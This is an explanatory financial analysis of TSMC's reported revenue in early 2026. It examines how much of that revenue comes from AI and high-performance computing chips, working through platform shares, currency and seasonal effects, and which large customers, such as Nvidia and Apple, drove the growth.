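# AI and high-performance computing at 61% of TSMC's revenue in the first quarter of 2026

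## What TSMC reported in April 2026 and what the 61% measures

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the world's largest contract chipmaker, manufactures chips that other companies design and sell. Each quarter it breaks down its revenue by the end markets its chips go into, which it calls platforms. On April 16, 2026, it reported that its largest platform, high-performance computing (HPC), brought in 61% of revenue in the first three months of the year, up from 46% two years earlier. HPC includes the AI chips TSMC makes for data centers, so its share of revenue is often used to gauge how much the company depends on AI. The gauge is rough because HPC also includes chips for personal computers and game consoles, and because the percentage is a share of all TSMC's revenue, including revenue from services such as packaging.

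### What a foundry sells

A foundry manufactures chips that other companies design. TSMC pioneered the pure form of this business in 1987 and has never sold a chip under its own name, so its customers need not fear competition from it. In its annual report for 2025, TSMC counted 534 customers and 12,682 products. Many customers are "fabless" companies, which design chips but own no factories. Others make whole systems and design chips for their own use. A few also compete with TSMC. In TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), the chairman and chief executive, C.C. Wei, described Intel as both a customer and a formidable competitor. Customers with headquarters in North America accounted for 75% of revenue in 2025. The large cloud companies, which run the data centers where AI chips end up, often buy from TSMC's customers, and Wei calls them his customers'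 customers.

The main production line produces wafers, thin discs of silicon that each carry many copies of a chip and are 12 inches across in the newer factories. The technology that forms the transistors comes in generations called process nodes, named in nanometers: 7, 5, 3 and, since the last quarter of 2025, 2. A smaller number means a newer node. Each generation brings a sizable but not huge gain. For A14, the successor to the 2-nanometer node that TSMC plans for 2028, Wei promised chips 10% to 15% faster at the same power, with close to 20% more circuitry in the same area. Old nodes stay in use for years because a chip for a car or a television seldom needs the newest one.

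The chips on a finished wafer must be packaged before they can be used. For most of the industry's history, this meant cutting the chips apart and putting each in a protective case. AI chips need more than this because their processors must draw data from memory very fast. TSMC's advanced packaging service, CoWoS, joins several processor chips and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) into one unit. TSMC charges for this work as well as for the wafers, and it also makes masks, the plates that carry a chip's pattern.

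### The first quarter of 2026

TSMC (2026) reported first-quarter revenue of $35.90 billion, up 40.6% from a year earlier and 6.4% from the previous quarter. Net income rose 58.3% from a year earlier to NT$572.48 billion, slightly more than half of revenue. Gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making the product, was 66.2%. TrendForce, a market research firm, noted that this was an all-time high, above the record of 62.3% set the quarter before.

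Revenue slightly beat TSMC's January forecast, and margin beat it by more than a percentage point. Wendell Huang, the chief financial officer, credited fuller factories and lower costs. Exchange rates had helped the margin relative to the fourth quarter, but they don't explain why results beat the forecast, because TSMC had assumed a rate of 31.6 Taiwan dollars to the US dollar and the actual average was 31.59.

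Most of the year's revenue growth came from higher volume. TSMC's *2026 First Quarter Earnings Conference* (2026), the slides for the April call, reports shipments equivalent to 4.17 million 12-inch wafers, 28.1% more than a year earlier. Revenue per wafer rose roughly 10%, from about $7,800 in early 2025 to about $8,600. This is not the price of a wafer, since the revenue includes packaging, but the rise means that TSMC was also selling more expensive work.

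Revenue by platform in the last two quarters divided as follows. The changes in the last column are in Taiwan dollars.

| Platform | Share, fourth quarter 2025 | Share, first quarter 2026 | Change in revenue on the quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPC | 55% | 61% | +20% |
| Smartphone | 32% | 26% | −11% |
| Internet of Things | 5% | 6% | +12% |
| Automotive | 5% | 4% | −7% |
| Digital consumer electronics | 1% | 1% | +28% |
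| Others | 2% | 2% | |

The 2% figure for other markets in the first quarter comes from Zacks, an investment research firm. TSMC's executives did not mention it on the call.

HPC's share of revenue rose six percentage points in a single quarter, a large move, but about a fourth of the rise reflects weakness in TSMC's other platforms, chiefly smartphones. HPC revenue rose from about NT$575 billion to about NT$692 billion, while revenue from the other platforms together fell by nearly NT$30 billion. If the other platforms' revenue had held level, HPC's share would have been between 59% and 60%.

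Some of that weakness is seasonal. A year earlier, Wendell Huang had also warned that smartphone seasonality would weigh on the first quarter, in TSMC's results for the end of 2024 (reproduced in Nenni, 2025, *TSMC Reports Fourth Quarter EPS of NT$14.45 (+38.8%)!!!!*). In 2026, higher memory prices added to the weakness. Wei said they had softened the cheaper end of the phone and PC markets, though expensive phones, which suit TSMC better, were still doing well. It is therefore better to compare the same quarter in different years than consecutive quarters, where HPC growth is mixed with seasonal changes in phone demand.

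Growth rates can also mislead when the base is small. Chang and Huang (2026), in *TSMC Q1 net profit hits record high*, a report for Taiwan's Central News Agency, named HPC, the Internet of Things and consumer electronics as the main drivers of sales because they grew 20%, 12% and 28% respectively. But HPC revenue rose by about NT$115 billion from the previous quarter, while the Internet of Things added about NT$7 billion and consumer electronics perhaps NT$2 billion or NT$3 billion.

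### Net revenue and wafer revenue

TSMC also breaks down its revenue by process node. In the first quarter, the 3-nanometer node accounted for 25%, 5-nanometer for 36% and 7-nanometer for 13%. The group TSMC calls "advanced technologies", which includes these three and the 2-nanometer node, made up 74%, and older nodes made up the rest. The 2-nanometer node was already in volume production, but it can have earned little or nothing yet, because the other three account for the full 74%.

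These percentages are shares of wafer revenue, while the platform percentages are shares of net revenue. TSMC's *Quarterly Management Report* (2026), which accompanied the January results, titles one table "Wafer Revenue by Technology" and the next "Net Revenue by Platform". Net revenue is all of TSMC's sales. Wafer revenue is the part that comes from processed silicon, excluding packaging, masks and other services. TSMC probably uses two bases for a practical reason. A wafer belongs to one node, but a CoWoS package may join chips from several, so its revenue has an obvious end market but no obvious place in a table of nodes.

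The 61% is a share of TSMC's total first-quarter revenue, though it is often wrongly described as a share of wafer revenue. The two are easy to confuse because Wendell Huang gave the node shares as percentages "of wafer revenue" and, a few sentences later, the platform shares as percentages of "our first quarter revenue". Chang and Huang made the opposite mistake, giving the node percentages as shares of total sales.

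Most of what is known about the gap between TSMC's wafer revenue and its total revenue concerns advanced packaging. In Webull's *TSMC (TSM) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*, the company confirmed in October 2025 that packaging was approaching 10% of total revenue. If packaging was exactly 10% in early 2026 and nothing else lay outside wafer revenue, wafer revenue would be about $32.3 billion. Taking 61% of that gives $19.7 billion for HPC, more than $2 billion below the correct figure of $21.9 billion, which is 61% of the $35.90 billion total.

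TSMC does not publish HPC's share of wafer revenue, but the same assumption gives a range for it. If HPC customers bought all of the packaging, HPC would hold 51 of the remaining 90 points, or 57%. If they bought packaging only in proportion to their other purchases, the share would stay at 61%. The actual share is probably between the two, since CoWoS serves HPC products but TSMC sells another type of advanced package for smartphones. Packaging therefore makes HPC's share of net revenue a little larger than its share of wafer revenue.

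Readers also cannot calculate from the two tables how much HPC revenue comes from 3-nanometer chips. The tables give HPC a 61% share and the 3-nanometer node a 25% share, but phones also use that node, and TSMC does not break down HPC revenue by node.

### What counts as HPC

TSMC's high-performance computing platform covers much more than the supercomputers its name suggests. In its annual report, TSMC says the platform "includes PCs, tablets, game consoles, servers, base stations and more". It lists the platform's chips as AI accelerators, processors for PCs and servers, consumer graphics processors, high-speed networking chips, and field-programmable gate arrays, which buyers can reconfigure after manufacture.

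TSMC counts a laptop's processor as HPC revenue, along with the chips in games consoles and mobile-phone masts. Elsewhere in the same report it mentions consoles among consumer electronics, but that passage describes the general uses of its chips and does not define the platforms. The consumer electronics platform covers televisions, set-top boxes and digital cameras. Tablets are perhaps the oddest inclusion in HPC, because a tablet's processor can be closely related to a phone's, and TSMC puts phones under smartphones.

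The 61% combines sales of products that can move in different directions. For 2026, TSMC projected a decline in PCs and low-teens percentage growth in server shipments. TSMC used the same list of devices in its annual report for 2024, so a change of definition did not cause the latest rise in the share.

The HPC category also excludes some AI chips. TSMC sorts chips by the product they go into, so a phone processor that runs AI models counts under smartphones. Chips for AI glasses count under the Internet of Things, and those for driver-assistance systems under automotive. "AI and HPC" is therefore a fair label for the category only if "AI" means AI in data centers and computers.

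TSMC has a separate, narrower category for AI accelerators. Wei gave the current definition in January 2025, in remarks that Nenni posted. It covers AI graphics processors (GPUs), custom AI chips that a company has designed for its own use (also called ASICs), and controllers for high-bandwidth memory, but only those used in data centers for training AI models or for inference (running trained models). Unlike HPC, AI accelerators have no regular line in TSMC's quarterly tables. TSMC occasionally discloses their approximate share of a full year's revenue. In TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei put that share in the high teens of percent for 2025, when HPC accounted for 58%.

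Central processors (CPUs) are the notable omission. Every AI server contains them, and their role is growing as AI systems take on longer tasks that involve ordinary software as well as the model. Charles Shi, an analyst at the investment bank Needham, asked in April whether TSMC would start to count them. Wei agreed that CPUs were becoming more important in AI data centers, but said TSMC could not tell a CPU for an AI server from one for a conventional server. He left open the possibility of counting them later. This is a real difficulty for a foundry, which knows what chips it has made and for whom, but not always where they will be used.

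TSMC's definition of AI accelerators also excludes the networking chips that link AI servers. A server CPU that a cloud company buys for an AI cluster counts as HPC revenue but not as AI accelerator revenue. The AI accelerator figure therefore understates what TSMC earns from AI data centers, while the HPC figure overstates it because it includes chips for PCs, consoles and other products.

### Growth in two currencies

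TSMC keeps its accounts in Taiwan dollars but forecasts revenue in US dollars, and the growth rate for the same sales can differ noticeably between the two currencies.

Take the 20% rise in HPC revenue. Total revenue in Taiwan dollars grew 8.4% on the quarter, and the HPC share went from 55% to 61%. HPC revenue therefore grew by a factor of

1.084 × 61/55 = 1.20,

or 20%. In US dollars total revenue grew only 6.4%, and the same sum gives

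1.064 × 61/55 = 1.18,

or about 18%. The US dollar bought 31.01 Taiwan dollars on average in the fourth quarter and 31.59 in the first, a rise of 1.9%, which lifted the Taiwan-dollar value of every sale in US dollars.

TSMC rounds the shares to whole percentages, so this calculation cannot by itself show which currency the published 20% is based on, but the previous quarter's figures can. In that quarter, HPC's share fell from 57% to 55%, yet TSMC reported 4% growth for the platform. Total revenue rose 5.7% in Taiwan dollars and 1.9% in US dollars. With the most favorable rounding, HPC revenue could have grown 4% in Taiwan dollars but almost not at all in US dollars. TSMC's platform growth rates are therefore in Taiwan dollars, and comparing them with the US-dollar revenue figures mixes units.

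Year over year, the exchange rate had the opposite effect. A US dollar bought 32.88 Taiwan dollars in early 2025, so revenue growth was 40.6% in US dollars but 35.1% in Taiwan dollars. The 61% share barely changes with the exchange rate, which affects HPC revenue and total revenue alike, so it is easier to compare across quarters than any of the growth rates.

### The April forecasts

TSMC forecast second-quarter revenue of $39.0 billion to $40.2 billion. The midpoint would be 10% above the first quarter and 32% above the second quarter of 2025. The company expected a gross margin of 65.5% to 67.5%. The midpoint of that range, 66.5%, was slightly above the new record, and the low end was slightly below it.

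TSMC raised its forecast of 2026 revenue growth in US dollars from "close to 30%" in January to "above 30%". The new forecast was still cautious. Revenue in 2025 was $122 billion, so growth of 30% would bring it to about $159 billion. First-quarter revenue and the midpoint of the second-quarter forecast add up to $75.5 billion, which leaves about $83 billion for the second half, or $41.5 billion a quarter. That is only 5% above what TSMC expected for the second quarter. As reasons for caution, Wei mentioned component prices and the economic uncertainty caused by the situation in the Middle East. He called demand for AI chips "extremely robust", and TSMC moved its planned capital spending for the year toward the top of its range.

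Supply was the more immediate limit. Wei said that a new factory takes two to three years to build and another year or two to reach full output, and he expected capacity to stay very tight through 2027. The platform shares of early 2026 therefore reflect what TSMC could make, which may differ from what its customers wanted to buy. Wei said that the company did not favor some customers over others while capacity was short.

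TSMC forecast revenue growth for AI accelerators but did not forecast the HPC share. In January it said accelerator revenue would grow by an average of mid-to-high fifties percent a year from 2024 to 2029, and in April Wei put the rate toward the higher fifties. When asked how far above 30% the company's total growth for 2026 might go, he told analysts to expect a more precise number in July.

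## How HPC overtook smartphones, 2023 to 2025

HPC was already TSMC's largest platform at the start of 2023, with 44% of revenue against 34% for smartphones. Smartphones caught up by the last quarter of 2023, when each platform had 43%. The growth rates TSMC gave for the following quarter imply fourth-quarter revenue of about NT$267 billion for one and NT$268 billion for the other, too close to say which was ahead. HPC moved ahead again in early 2024, and by early 2026 it led by 35 percentage points.

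TSMC's quarterly reports show the following shares of net revenue. The last column compares each HPC share with the same quarter a year before.

| Quarter | HPC | Smartphone | HPC, change on the year (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 | 44% | 34% | |
| Q2 2023 | 44% | 33% | |
| Q3 2023 | 42% | 39% | |
| Q4 2023 | 43% | 43% | |
| Q1 2024 | 46% | 38% | +2 |
| Q2 2024 | 52% | 33% | +8 |
| Q3 2024 | 51% | 34% | +9 |
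| Q4 2024 | 53% | 35% | +10 |
| Q1 2025 | 59% | 28% | +13 |
| Q2 2025 | 60% | 27% | +8 |
| Q3 2025 | 57% | 30% | +6 |
| Q4 2025 | 55% | 32% | +2 |
| Q1 2026 | 61% | 26% | +2 |

HPC's share was 46% in the first quarter of 2024, though some descriptions of the April 2026 result put it at "just over 40%" two years earlier. The lower figure fits the second half of 2023, when the share was 42% in the third quarter and 43% in the fourth. Measuring from then makes the rise 18 or 19 points instead of 15, and compares a busy season for phone chips with a slow one.

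### Most of the rise came in one year

HPC's share of revenue rose by about 2 points in the year to early 2024, based on rounded percentages. For the next two years, the gains can be calculated more precisely from TSMC's accounts (TSMC, 2026), which list revenue by platform in Taiwan dollars. The share rose 12.4 points, from 46.4% in the first quarter of 2024 to 58.8% in the first quarter of 2025, and then 2.5 points to 61.3% in the first quarter of 2026. About five-sixths of the two-year rise had happened by March 2025, and the 61% that TSMC announced in April 2026 was a small increase from 59% a year earlier. TSMC (2026) reported a further rise to 66% in the next quarter.

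HPC's share of revenue made its first six-point jump in the second quarter of 2024, from 46% to 52%. TSMC reported that HPC revenue grew 28% that quarter, while smartphone revenue slipped 1%. Smartphone revenue had already had its seasonal fall, so the jump came almost entirely from HPC growth. AnandTech's *TSMCs Q2'24 Results* (2024) attributed it to demand for AI processors and a rebound in the PC market. TSMC doesn't divide HPC revenue by product, so how much each contributed is unclear, but the PC rebound is a reason not to credit the whole jump to AI.

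HPC's share rose by another six points in the first quarter of 2025, from 53% to 59%, this time mainly because smartphone revenue fell. The monthly figures in TSMC's *2024 Monthly Revenue* add up to NT$868 billion for the last quarter of 2024. At the published shares, roughly NT$460 billion of that came from HPC and NT$304 billion from smartphones. In the next quarter HPC brought in NT$493 billion, up about 7%, and smartphones NT$234 billion, down more than a fifth.

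According to the accounts, the Internet of Things made up 5.4% of revenue in the first quarter of 2026, but TSMC published 6%, apparently so that the percentages would add up to 100. The published figures for HPC and smartphones are rounded normally.

They also give wafer revenue directly, as NT$968 billion in the same quarter, or 85% of the total. The remaining 15% is well above the 10% that packaging was approaching in late 2025, so either packaging had grown or masks and other services made up several percent of revenue. If HPC customers had bought everything in that 15%, HPC's share of wafer revenue would have been about 55%, rather than the 57% that a 10% allowance for packaging implies.

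### The smartphone season

Apple and other phone makers launch many of their most important models in the autumn, and TSMC has to make the chips beforehand. Its smartphone revenue therefore tends to be high in the second half of the year and low in the first. In the table, smartphones' share of revenue rose in both the third and fourth quarters of 2023, 2024 and 2025, then fell by five, seven and six points respectively in the first quarter of the following year.

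The slack season for smartphones can reduce TSMC's total revenue. In the first quarter of 2024, smartphone revenue fell 16% from the previous quarter, while HPC revenue grew only 3%. TSMC (2024) reported that total revenue fell 3.8% in US dollars, to $18.87 billion. The company attributed the decline to smartphone seasonality, which it expected to continue into the second quarter. The slowdown also reduced the 3-nanometer node, then TSMC's newest, from 15% of wafer revenue to 9%, though its share returned to 15% one quarter later.

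HPC's share moves the other way, but less regularly. It has risen in the first quarter every year, but it fell in the fourth quarter only in 2025. In 2023 and 2024 it fell in the third quarter and edged up in the fourth, because HPC revenue grew fast enough to offset the seasonal rise in smartphone revenue. In the third quarter of 2024, when TSMC (2024) described both smartphone and AI-related demand as strong, HPC's share fell by only one percentage point.

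Late 2025 is the period most open to misreading. The HPC share fell from 60% in the second quarter to 57% in the third and 55% in the fourth, which on its own could pass for a weakening of AI demand. But HPC revenue did not fall. According to TSMC's *Q3 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2025), it was flat in the third quarter while smartphone revenue rose 19%. Total revenue grew 6% in Taiwan dollars, and a flat platform with 60% of the old total has

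60% / 1.06 = 57%

of the new one. In the fourth quarter HPC grew 4% and smartphones 11%, so the share fell again.

The usual headline, that HPC's share rose from 46% to 61%, is a fair comparison because both figures are for first quarters. Comparing 55% in late 2025 with 61% in early 2026 is misleading, because the share normally rises by three to six points at that time of year. Full-year figures avoid this seasonal effect. In its report for the end of 2025, TSMC (2026) put HPC at 51% of revenue for 2024 and 58% for 2025, while smartphones fell from 35% to 29%. Over the four quarters to March 2026, HPC's share works out at about 58%, which is a better estimate of its level at the time than the seasonally high 61%.

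The strength of the phone season varies, so even the same quarter in different years is not perfectly comparable. Smartphone revenue fell 11% in the first quarter of 2026, about half the fall of a year earlier. If it had fallen as steeply as in 2025, total revenue would have been smaller and HPC's share would have been about 63% instead of 61%. The year-on-year gain of 2.5 points therefore probably understates HPC's progress a little.

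### Where two years of growth came from

HPC's share of TSMC's revenue rose because HPC revenue grew, not because combined revenue from the other platforms shrank. HPC revenue increased from about $8.7 billion in the first quarter of 2024 (46% of $18.87 billion) to about $21.9 billion in the first quarter of 2026 (61% of $35.90 billion). That $13.2 billion increase made up roughly 78% of the $17.0 billion growth in TSMC's total revenue.

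The next table uses the unrounded amounts from TSMC's accounts, converted at each quarter's average exchange rate. They differ from the figures above by less than $0.1 billion and give the same 78%.

| Revenue, US$ billions | Q1 2023 | Q1 2024 | Q1 2025 | Q1 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPC | 7.41 | 8.75 | 15.00 | 21.99 |
| Smartphone | 5.73 | 7.17 | 7.10 | 9.31 |
| All other platforms | 3.57 | 2.96 | 3.42 | 4.60 |
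| Total | 16.72 | 18.87 | 25.53 | 35.90 |

Smartphone revenue grew by 30% over the two years, from $7.2 billion to $9.3 billion, and made up 13% of TSMC's growth. The remaining platforms made up 10%. Phones lost share because 30% was far below the company's overall growth of 90%. A platform's new share is its old share multiplied by its own growth factor and divided by the growth factor of the total. For smartphones this gives

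38% × 1.30 / 1.90 = 26%,

and for HPC, whose revenue multiplied by 2.51,

46% × 2.51 / 1.90 = 61%.

Smartphones would have had to grow by 90%, not 30%, just to keep their 38%.

In the first year, HPC revenue rose 71% and accounted for 94% of TSMC's growth. Smartphone revenue was flat, down about 1% in US dollars and up 4% in Taiwan dollars. Growth was broader in the second year. HPC revenue rose 47%, smartphone revenue 31% and revenue from the other platforms 34%, so HPC's share of the growth fell to 67%.

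HPC's share of revenue rises when HPC supplies a larger percentage of new revenue than it held of existing revenue. It began the first year with 46% of revenue and supplied 94% of that year's growth, so its share rose steeply. It began the second year with 59% and supplied 67% of the growth, so its share rose more slowly. HPC added more revenue in the second year ($7.0 billion) than in the first ($6.3 billion), but its share rose more slowly mainly because TSMC's other business had started growing again.

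Higher prices may have raised revenue from the other platforms as well as HPC. MacroMicro (2026), a research firm, attributed the year's revenue growth to strong HPC demand and to price increases on advanced nodes. Expensive phones also use chips made on those nodes, so some of the 31% could reflect higher wafer prices rather than more wafers. TSMC does not publish shipments by platform, so the split between price and volume is unknown.

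The annual figures show a similar pattern with less seasonal variation. TSMC reported that in 2025 HPC revenue grew 48%, automotive 34%, the Internet of Things 15% and smartphones 11%, while digital consumer electronics stayed flat. Total revenue grew 31.6% in Taiwan dollars. Automotive grew slightly faster than the company as a whole, but it started from about 5% of revenue and so added little to the total. HPC produced close to four-fifths of the year's growth and smartphones about a tenth.

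### The weak market outside AI

HPC's largest annual gain in share followed a downturn in much of the chip industry. In 2023 many chip buyers had excess stock and cut their orders while they used it up. TSMC's revenue in the second quarter of that year was $15.68 billion, down 6% in US dollars from the first quarter.

The recovery was slow. In TSMC's *Q1 2024 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2024), C.C. Wei lowered the company's forecast for 2024 growth in the semiconductor market, excluding memory, to about 10%. He expected the foundry industry to grow by a mid-to-high-teens percentage, and noted that both rates were measured from the low base of 2023. TSMC kept its own growth forecast at a low-to-mid-twenties percentage in US dollars. Wei did not report until October 2025 that markets outside AI had "bottomed out" and were seeing a mild recovery, and he said much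 the same in January 2026.

The smaller platforms' revenue fell the most. Their combined revenue dropped 17%, from $3.57 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to $2.96 billion a year later, and the Internet of Things went from 9% of TSMC's revenue to 6%. In the first quarter of 2025, the smaller platforms' combined revenue was still below its level of two years before.

Between early 2023 and early 2024, smartphone revenue grew 25% in US dollars and HPC revenue only 18%, yet HPC still gained two points of share because the smaller platforms declined. Smartphones gained share for the same reason. HPC wasn't overtaking smartphones at that stage, and TSMC's platform figures in April 2024 gave little reason to expect what happened over the following twelve months.

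The slump outside AI made about three percentage points of the rise in HPC's share come a year early, but it had little effect on the 61% reached in early 2026. TSMC's revenue outside HPC grew 4% in the year to the first quarter of 2025 and 32% in the year after, an average of about 17% a year. If it had grown at a steady 17%, HPC's share would have been about 56% in early 2025, not 59%. The share in early 2026 would still have been 61%, because by then the other platforms had made up the lost ground and HPC revenue had grown two and a half times.

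## The customers and products behind the rise

TSMC's accounts show how fast HPC revenue grew but identify the large customers only by letter. They name a few smaller customers because TSMC owns part of them, including Global Unichip, a Taiwanese company that designs custom chips for other firms and is 35% owned by TSMC. Sales to Global Unichip were about NT$31 billion in 2025, less than 1% of TSMC's revenue. The large customers have to be inferred, but the top two are fairly clearly Nvidia, the leading designer of AI accelerators, and Apple.

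### Customer A and customer B

Accounting rules require a company to disclose the revenue from each customer that accounts for at least 10% of the total, but allow it to withhold the customer's name. TSMC reported two such customers for 2025. Customer A paid NT$727.0 billion, or 19% of revenue, more than double the NT$352.3 billion (12%) it paid in 2024. Customer B paid NT$645.2 billion, up 3%, but its share of revenue fell from 22% to 17%.

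The main clue to customer A's identity came from Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. According to TechSpot, a podcast host recalled that a young Huang had promised TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, that he would become one of his biggest customers. Huang laughed and replied, "Morris will be happy to know Nvidia is TSMC's largest customer now." Asia Business Daily's *Nvidia Surpasses Apple to Become TSMC's Largest Customer Amid AI Boom* combined that remark with TSMC's figures and inferred that customer A was Nvidia and customer B was Apple, which had been the largest customer for years. TSMC has confirmed neither name. Asked about the ranking, its chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, said "We don't discuss that," according to Culpium's January 2026 newsletter article *Apple is Fighting for TSMC Capacity as Nvidia Takes Center Stage*.

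Jensen Huang was speaking of the present, while the accounts cover all of 2025, so his remark alone doesn't settle which customer is Nvidia. Culpium, drawing on supply-chain sources, reported only that Nvidia had probably been TSMC's largest customer in at least one or two quarters of the year. The growth rates make the identification much firmer. Culpium estimated that Apple's product sales would grow 3.6% in 2025, and Nvidia's sales 62% in its fiscal year to January 2026. Customer B's payments rose 3% in Taiwan dollars, or about 7% in US dollars, which fits Apple and not Nvidia.

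TSMC reassigns its customer letters as the ranking changes. Customer B in the 2025 report was customer A in the 2024 report, so the next table is organized by company, using inferred names, rather than by letter.

| Customer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | under 10% | NT$352.3 billion, 12% | NT$727.0 billion, 19% |
| Apple | NT$546.6 billion, 25% | NT$624.3 billion, 22% | NT$645.2 billion, 17% |
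| Not identified | NT$241.2 billion, 11% | under 10% | under 10% |

The newsletter TechSoda thought the unidentified company was very likely AMD, which designs both processors and AI accelerators, but this is a guess. TechSoda also mistakenly named Nvidia as the second-largest customer in both 2023 and 2024, with 11% and then 12% of revenue. TSMC's table shows that these were two different companies, and that the one with 12% in 2024 had been below 10% in 2023. If Nvidia is the 12% customer, it paid TSMC less than NT$216 billion in 2023, and its purchases more than tripled in two years.

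Wang noted in *Nvidia overtakes Apple as TSMC's largest customer* that Nvidia was among TSMC's largest customers in the early 2000s, and that Apple took first place in the 2010s with processors for the iPhone and iPad. Culpium calculated that TSMC's sales would have fallen in 2018 without Apple's additional orders.

### Nvidia's part in the rise of HPC

HPC revenue grew by NT$716 billion in 2025, from NT$1,477 billion to NT$2,193 billion. Nvidia's payments to TSMC grew by NT$375 billion. Apart from some chips for cars, which belong to another platform, nearly everything Nvidia buys from TSMC should count as HPC. On that basis, Nvidia accounted for about half of HPC's growth, and its share of HPC revenue rose from 24% to 33%.

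The effect on HPC's share of revenue is easiest to see by taking Nvidia out of both HPC and the total. In 2024 HPC would then have made up

(1,477 − 352) / (2,894 − 352) = 44%

of TSMC's revenue, and in 2025

(2,193 − 727) / (3,809 − 727) = 48%.

Excluding Nvidia, HPC's share of TSMC's revenue rose 3.3 percentage points before rounding, compared with 6.5 points including it. Nvidia therefore accounted for roughly half of the year's gain in share. The rest of the gain is still substantial, because HPC purchases by all other companies together grew 30%.

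Nvidia's 19% includes networking chips and graphics chips for games, so it is not directly comparable with the high-teens share that C.C. Wei gave for AI accelerators in 2025.

Apple's share of TSMC's revenue fell from 22% to 17% in 2025 because TSMC's total revenue grew by almost a third while Apple's payments rose only slightly. Apple's share does not correspond to the smartphone platform because Apple also buys HPC chips for its Mac computers, as Culpium pointed out. TSMC's smartphone revenue grew by NT$106 billion in 2025, but Apple's purchases of all kinds grew by only NT$21 billion, so most of the growth in phone chips probably came from companies such as Qualcomm and MediaTek, which supply other phone makers.

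Outside analysts expected Nvidia and Apple to buy more from TSMC in 2026. Bajarin (2026), in *The Reordering To AI/HPC*, estimated that Nvidia would pay TSMC about $33 billion, or 22% of its revenue, and Apple about $27 billion, or 18%. Asia Business Daily cited a forecast by DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese research firm and news outlet, that the two would together account for more than 40% of TSMC's revenue.

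Bajarin's growth rates, 47% for Nvidia and 20% for Apple, imply that each paid TSMC about $22 billion in 2025. TSMC's accounts, which its board approved three weeks after he published, show roughly $23 billion from Nvidia and $21 billion from Apple. His estimates were close, but he expected Nvidia to pass Apple in 2026, and it had already done so in 2025. His percentages of TSMC's 2026 revenue look slightly high even if his dollar amounts are right, because they imply total revenue of $150 billion, while TSMC's January forecast implied about $159 billion. On the larger total, Nvidia would account for 21% and Apple 17%.

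### The other large customers

TSMC's ten largest customers accounted for 68% of revenue in 2022, 70% in 2023 and 76% in 2024, according to its 2024 annual report. The top two customers' combined share fell from 36% to 34% in 2024, so the increase that year came from the other eight, whose share rose from about 34% to about 42%. In 2025 the top two's share returned to 36% because of Nvidia.

TSMC gave two reasons for its customer concentration. One is the shift toward mobile and HPC devices, in which only a limited number of companies have succeeded. The other is that companies selling whole systems increasingly design their own chips and deal directly with a foundry. TSMC warned that its sales could vary significantly if growth in these customers' products, particularly in AI, was volatile.

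Customers headquartered in the United States accounted for 74% of TSMC's revenue in 2025, up from 69% in 2024. That was nearly all of the 75% TSMC reported for North America. These customers also accounted for NT$842 billion, or 92%, of the NT$915 billion in revenue growth in 2025. The figures are based on where customers have their headquarters, not where the chips end up.

TSMC's growth in 2025 came mainly from American customers, but not from Nvidia alone. Subtracting Nvidia's and Apple's purchases from the American total leaves NT$1,016 billion in 2024 and NT$1,463 billion in 2025, a rise of 44%. The remaining American customers, which include AMD, Broadcom, Intel and Qualcomm, made up 38% of TSMC's revenue in 2025, more than Nvidia and Apple combined. Purchases by customers based outside the United States rose only 8%.

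Some of the other American demand has little to do with AI. Bajarin wrote that Intel was briefly among TSMC's five largest customers because it relied on TSMC for most of its products, including PC processors.

### Nvidia's accelerators

TSMC sells an improved version of its 5-nanometer technology under the name 4-nanometer. Its quarterly tables have no separate row for 4-nanometer, so a chip that its designer calls 4-nanometer counts toward the 5-nanometer share.

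Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators belong in that row. Each main data-center version contains two dies (single pieces of silicon cut from a wafer), both close to the largest size that chipmaking equipment can print. TSMC joins them to stacks of high-bandwidth memory using CoWoS-L. In this form of CoWoS, the chips sit on a layer of fine wiring, with small pieces of silicon embedded where the connections must be densest. Rubin, the next generation, moves to the 3-nanometer node but still places two large dies beside stacked memory.

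Blackwell probably accounts for much of the 37% rise in TSMC's revenue from its 5-nanometer node in 2025, an increase of NT$319 billion. The newest processors for expensive phones had by then moved to 3-nanometer, so without another large source of demand, revenue from the older node would normally have leveled off or fallen.

The order in which customers adopt new nodes is also changing. Apple's phone processors were the first products made on several earlier nodes, and Culpium described Apple as a major buyer of 2-nanometer wafers. But TSMC developed the node after 2-nanometer, A16, mainly for HPC. A16 delivers power through the back of the chip, which leaves more room on the front for signal wiring. TechNode's *Nvidia CEO says TSMC needs to double capacity in a decade* (2026) reported that Nvidia was among the first to adopt A16. Culpium expected the next node, A14, to suit Apple better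 because TSMC designed it for both phones and HPC from the start.

### Custom AI chips

Several of Nvidia's customers also design their own accelerators, including Google (TPU), Amazon (Trainium) and Meta (MTIA). OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it was developing a chip with Broadcom. A custom chip does fewer things than a general-purpose GPU, but a company that runs the same kinds of AI model at large scale can save money and power by giving up flexibility it does not need.

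Most of these companies share the work with a chip designer. Google determines the TPU's architecture, and Broadcom supplies components such as high-speed connections and helps turn the plan into a design TSMC can manufacture. When Broadcom orders the wafers, TSMC counts the revenue from a Google chip as revenue from Broadcom, so a ranking of TSMC's customers understates the role of the cloud companies.

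Bajarin estimated that Broadcom would pay TSMC about $12 billion in 2026, 132% more than in 2025, and attributed the increase to the TPU. The $12 billion would be between 7% and 8% of the revenue TSMC was then forecasting. He expected Broadcom to rise from seventh to fourth among TSMC's customers and to have the fastest growth in wafer demand of any of them. These estimates come from a model built outside TSMC, which did not have to disclose a figure for Broadcom because it was below the 10% threshold.

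Newer chip designs use newer process nodes. Amazon's Trainium3 uses a 3-nanometer process, while the MTIA chip Meta presented in 2024 uses a 5-nanometer one. Designs that need high-bandwidth memory generally use CoWoS or similar packaging. OpenAI and Broadcom planned to begin deploying their chip in the second half of 2026, too late to have contributed much to HPC's 61% share in the first quarter.

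### AMD, server processors and networking

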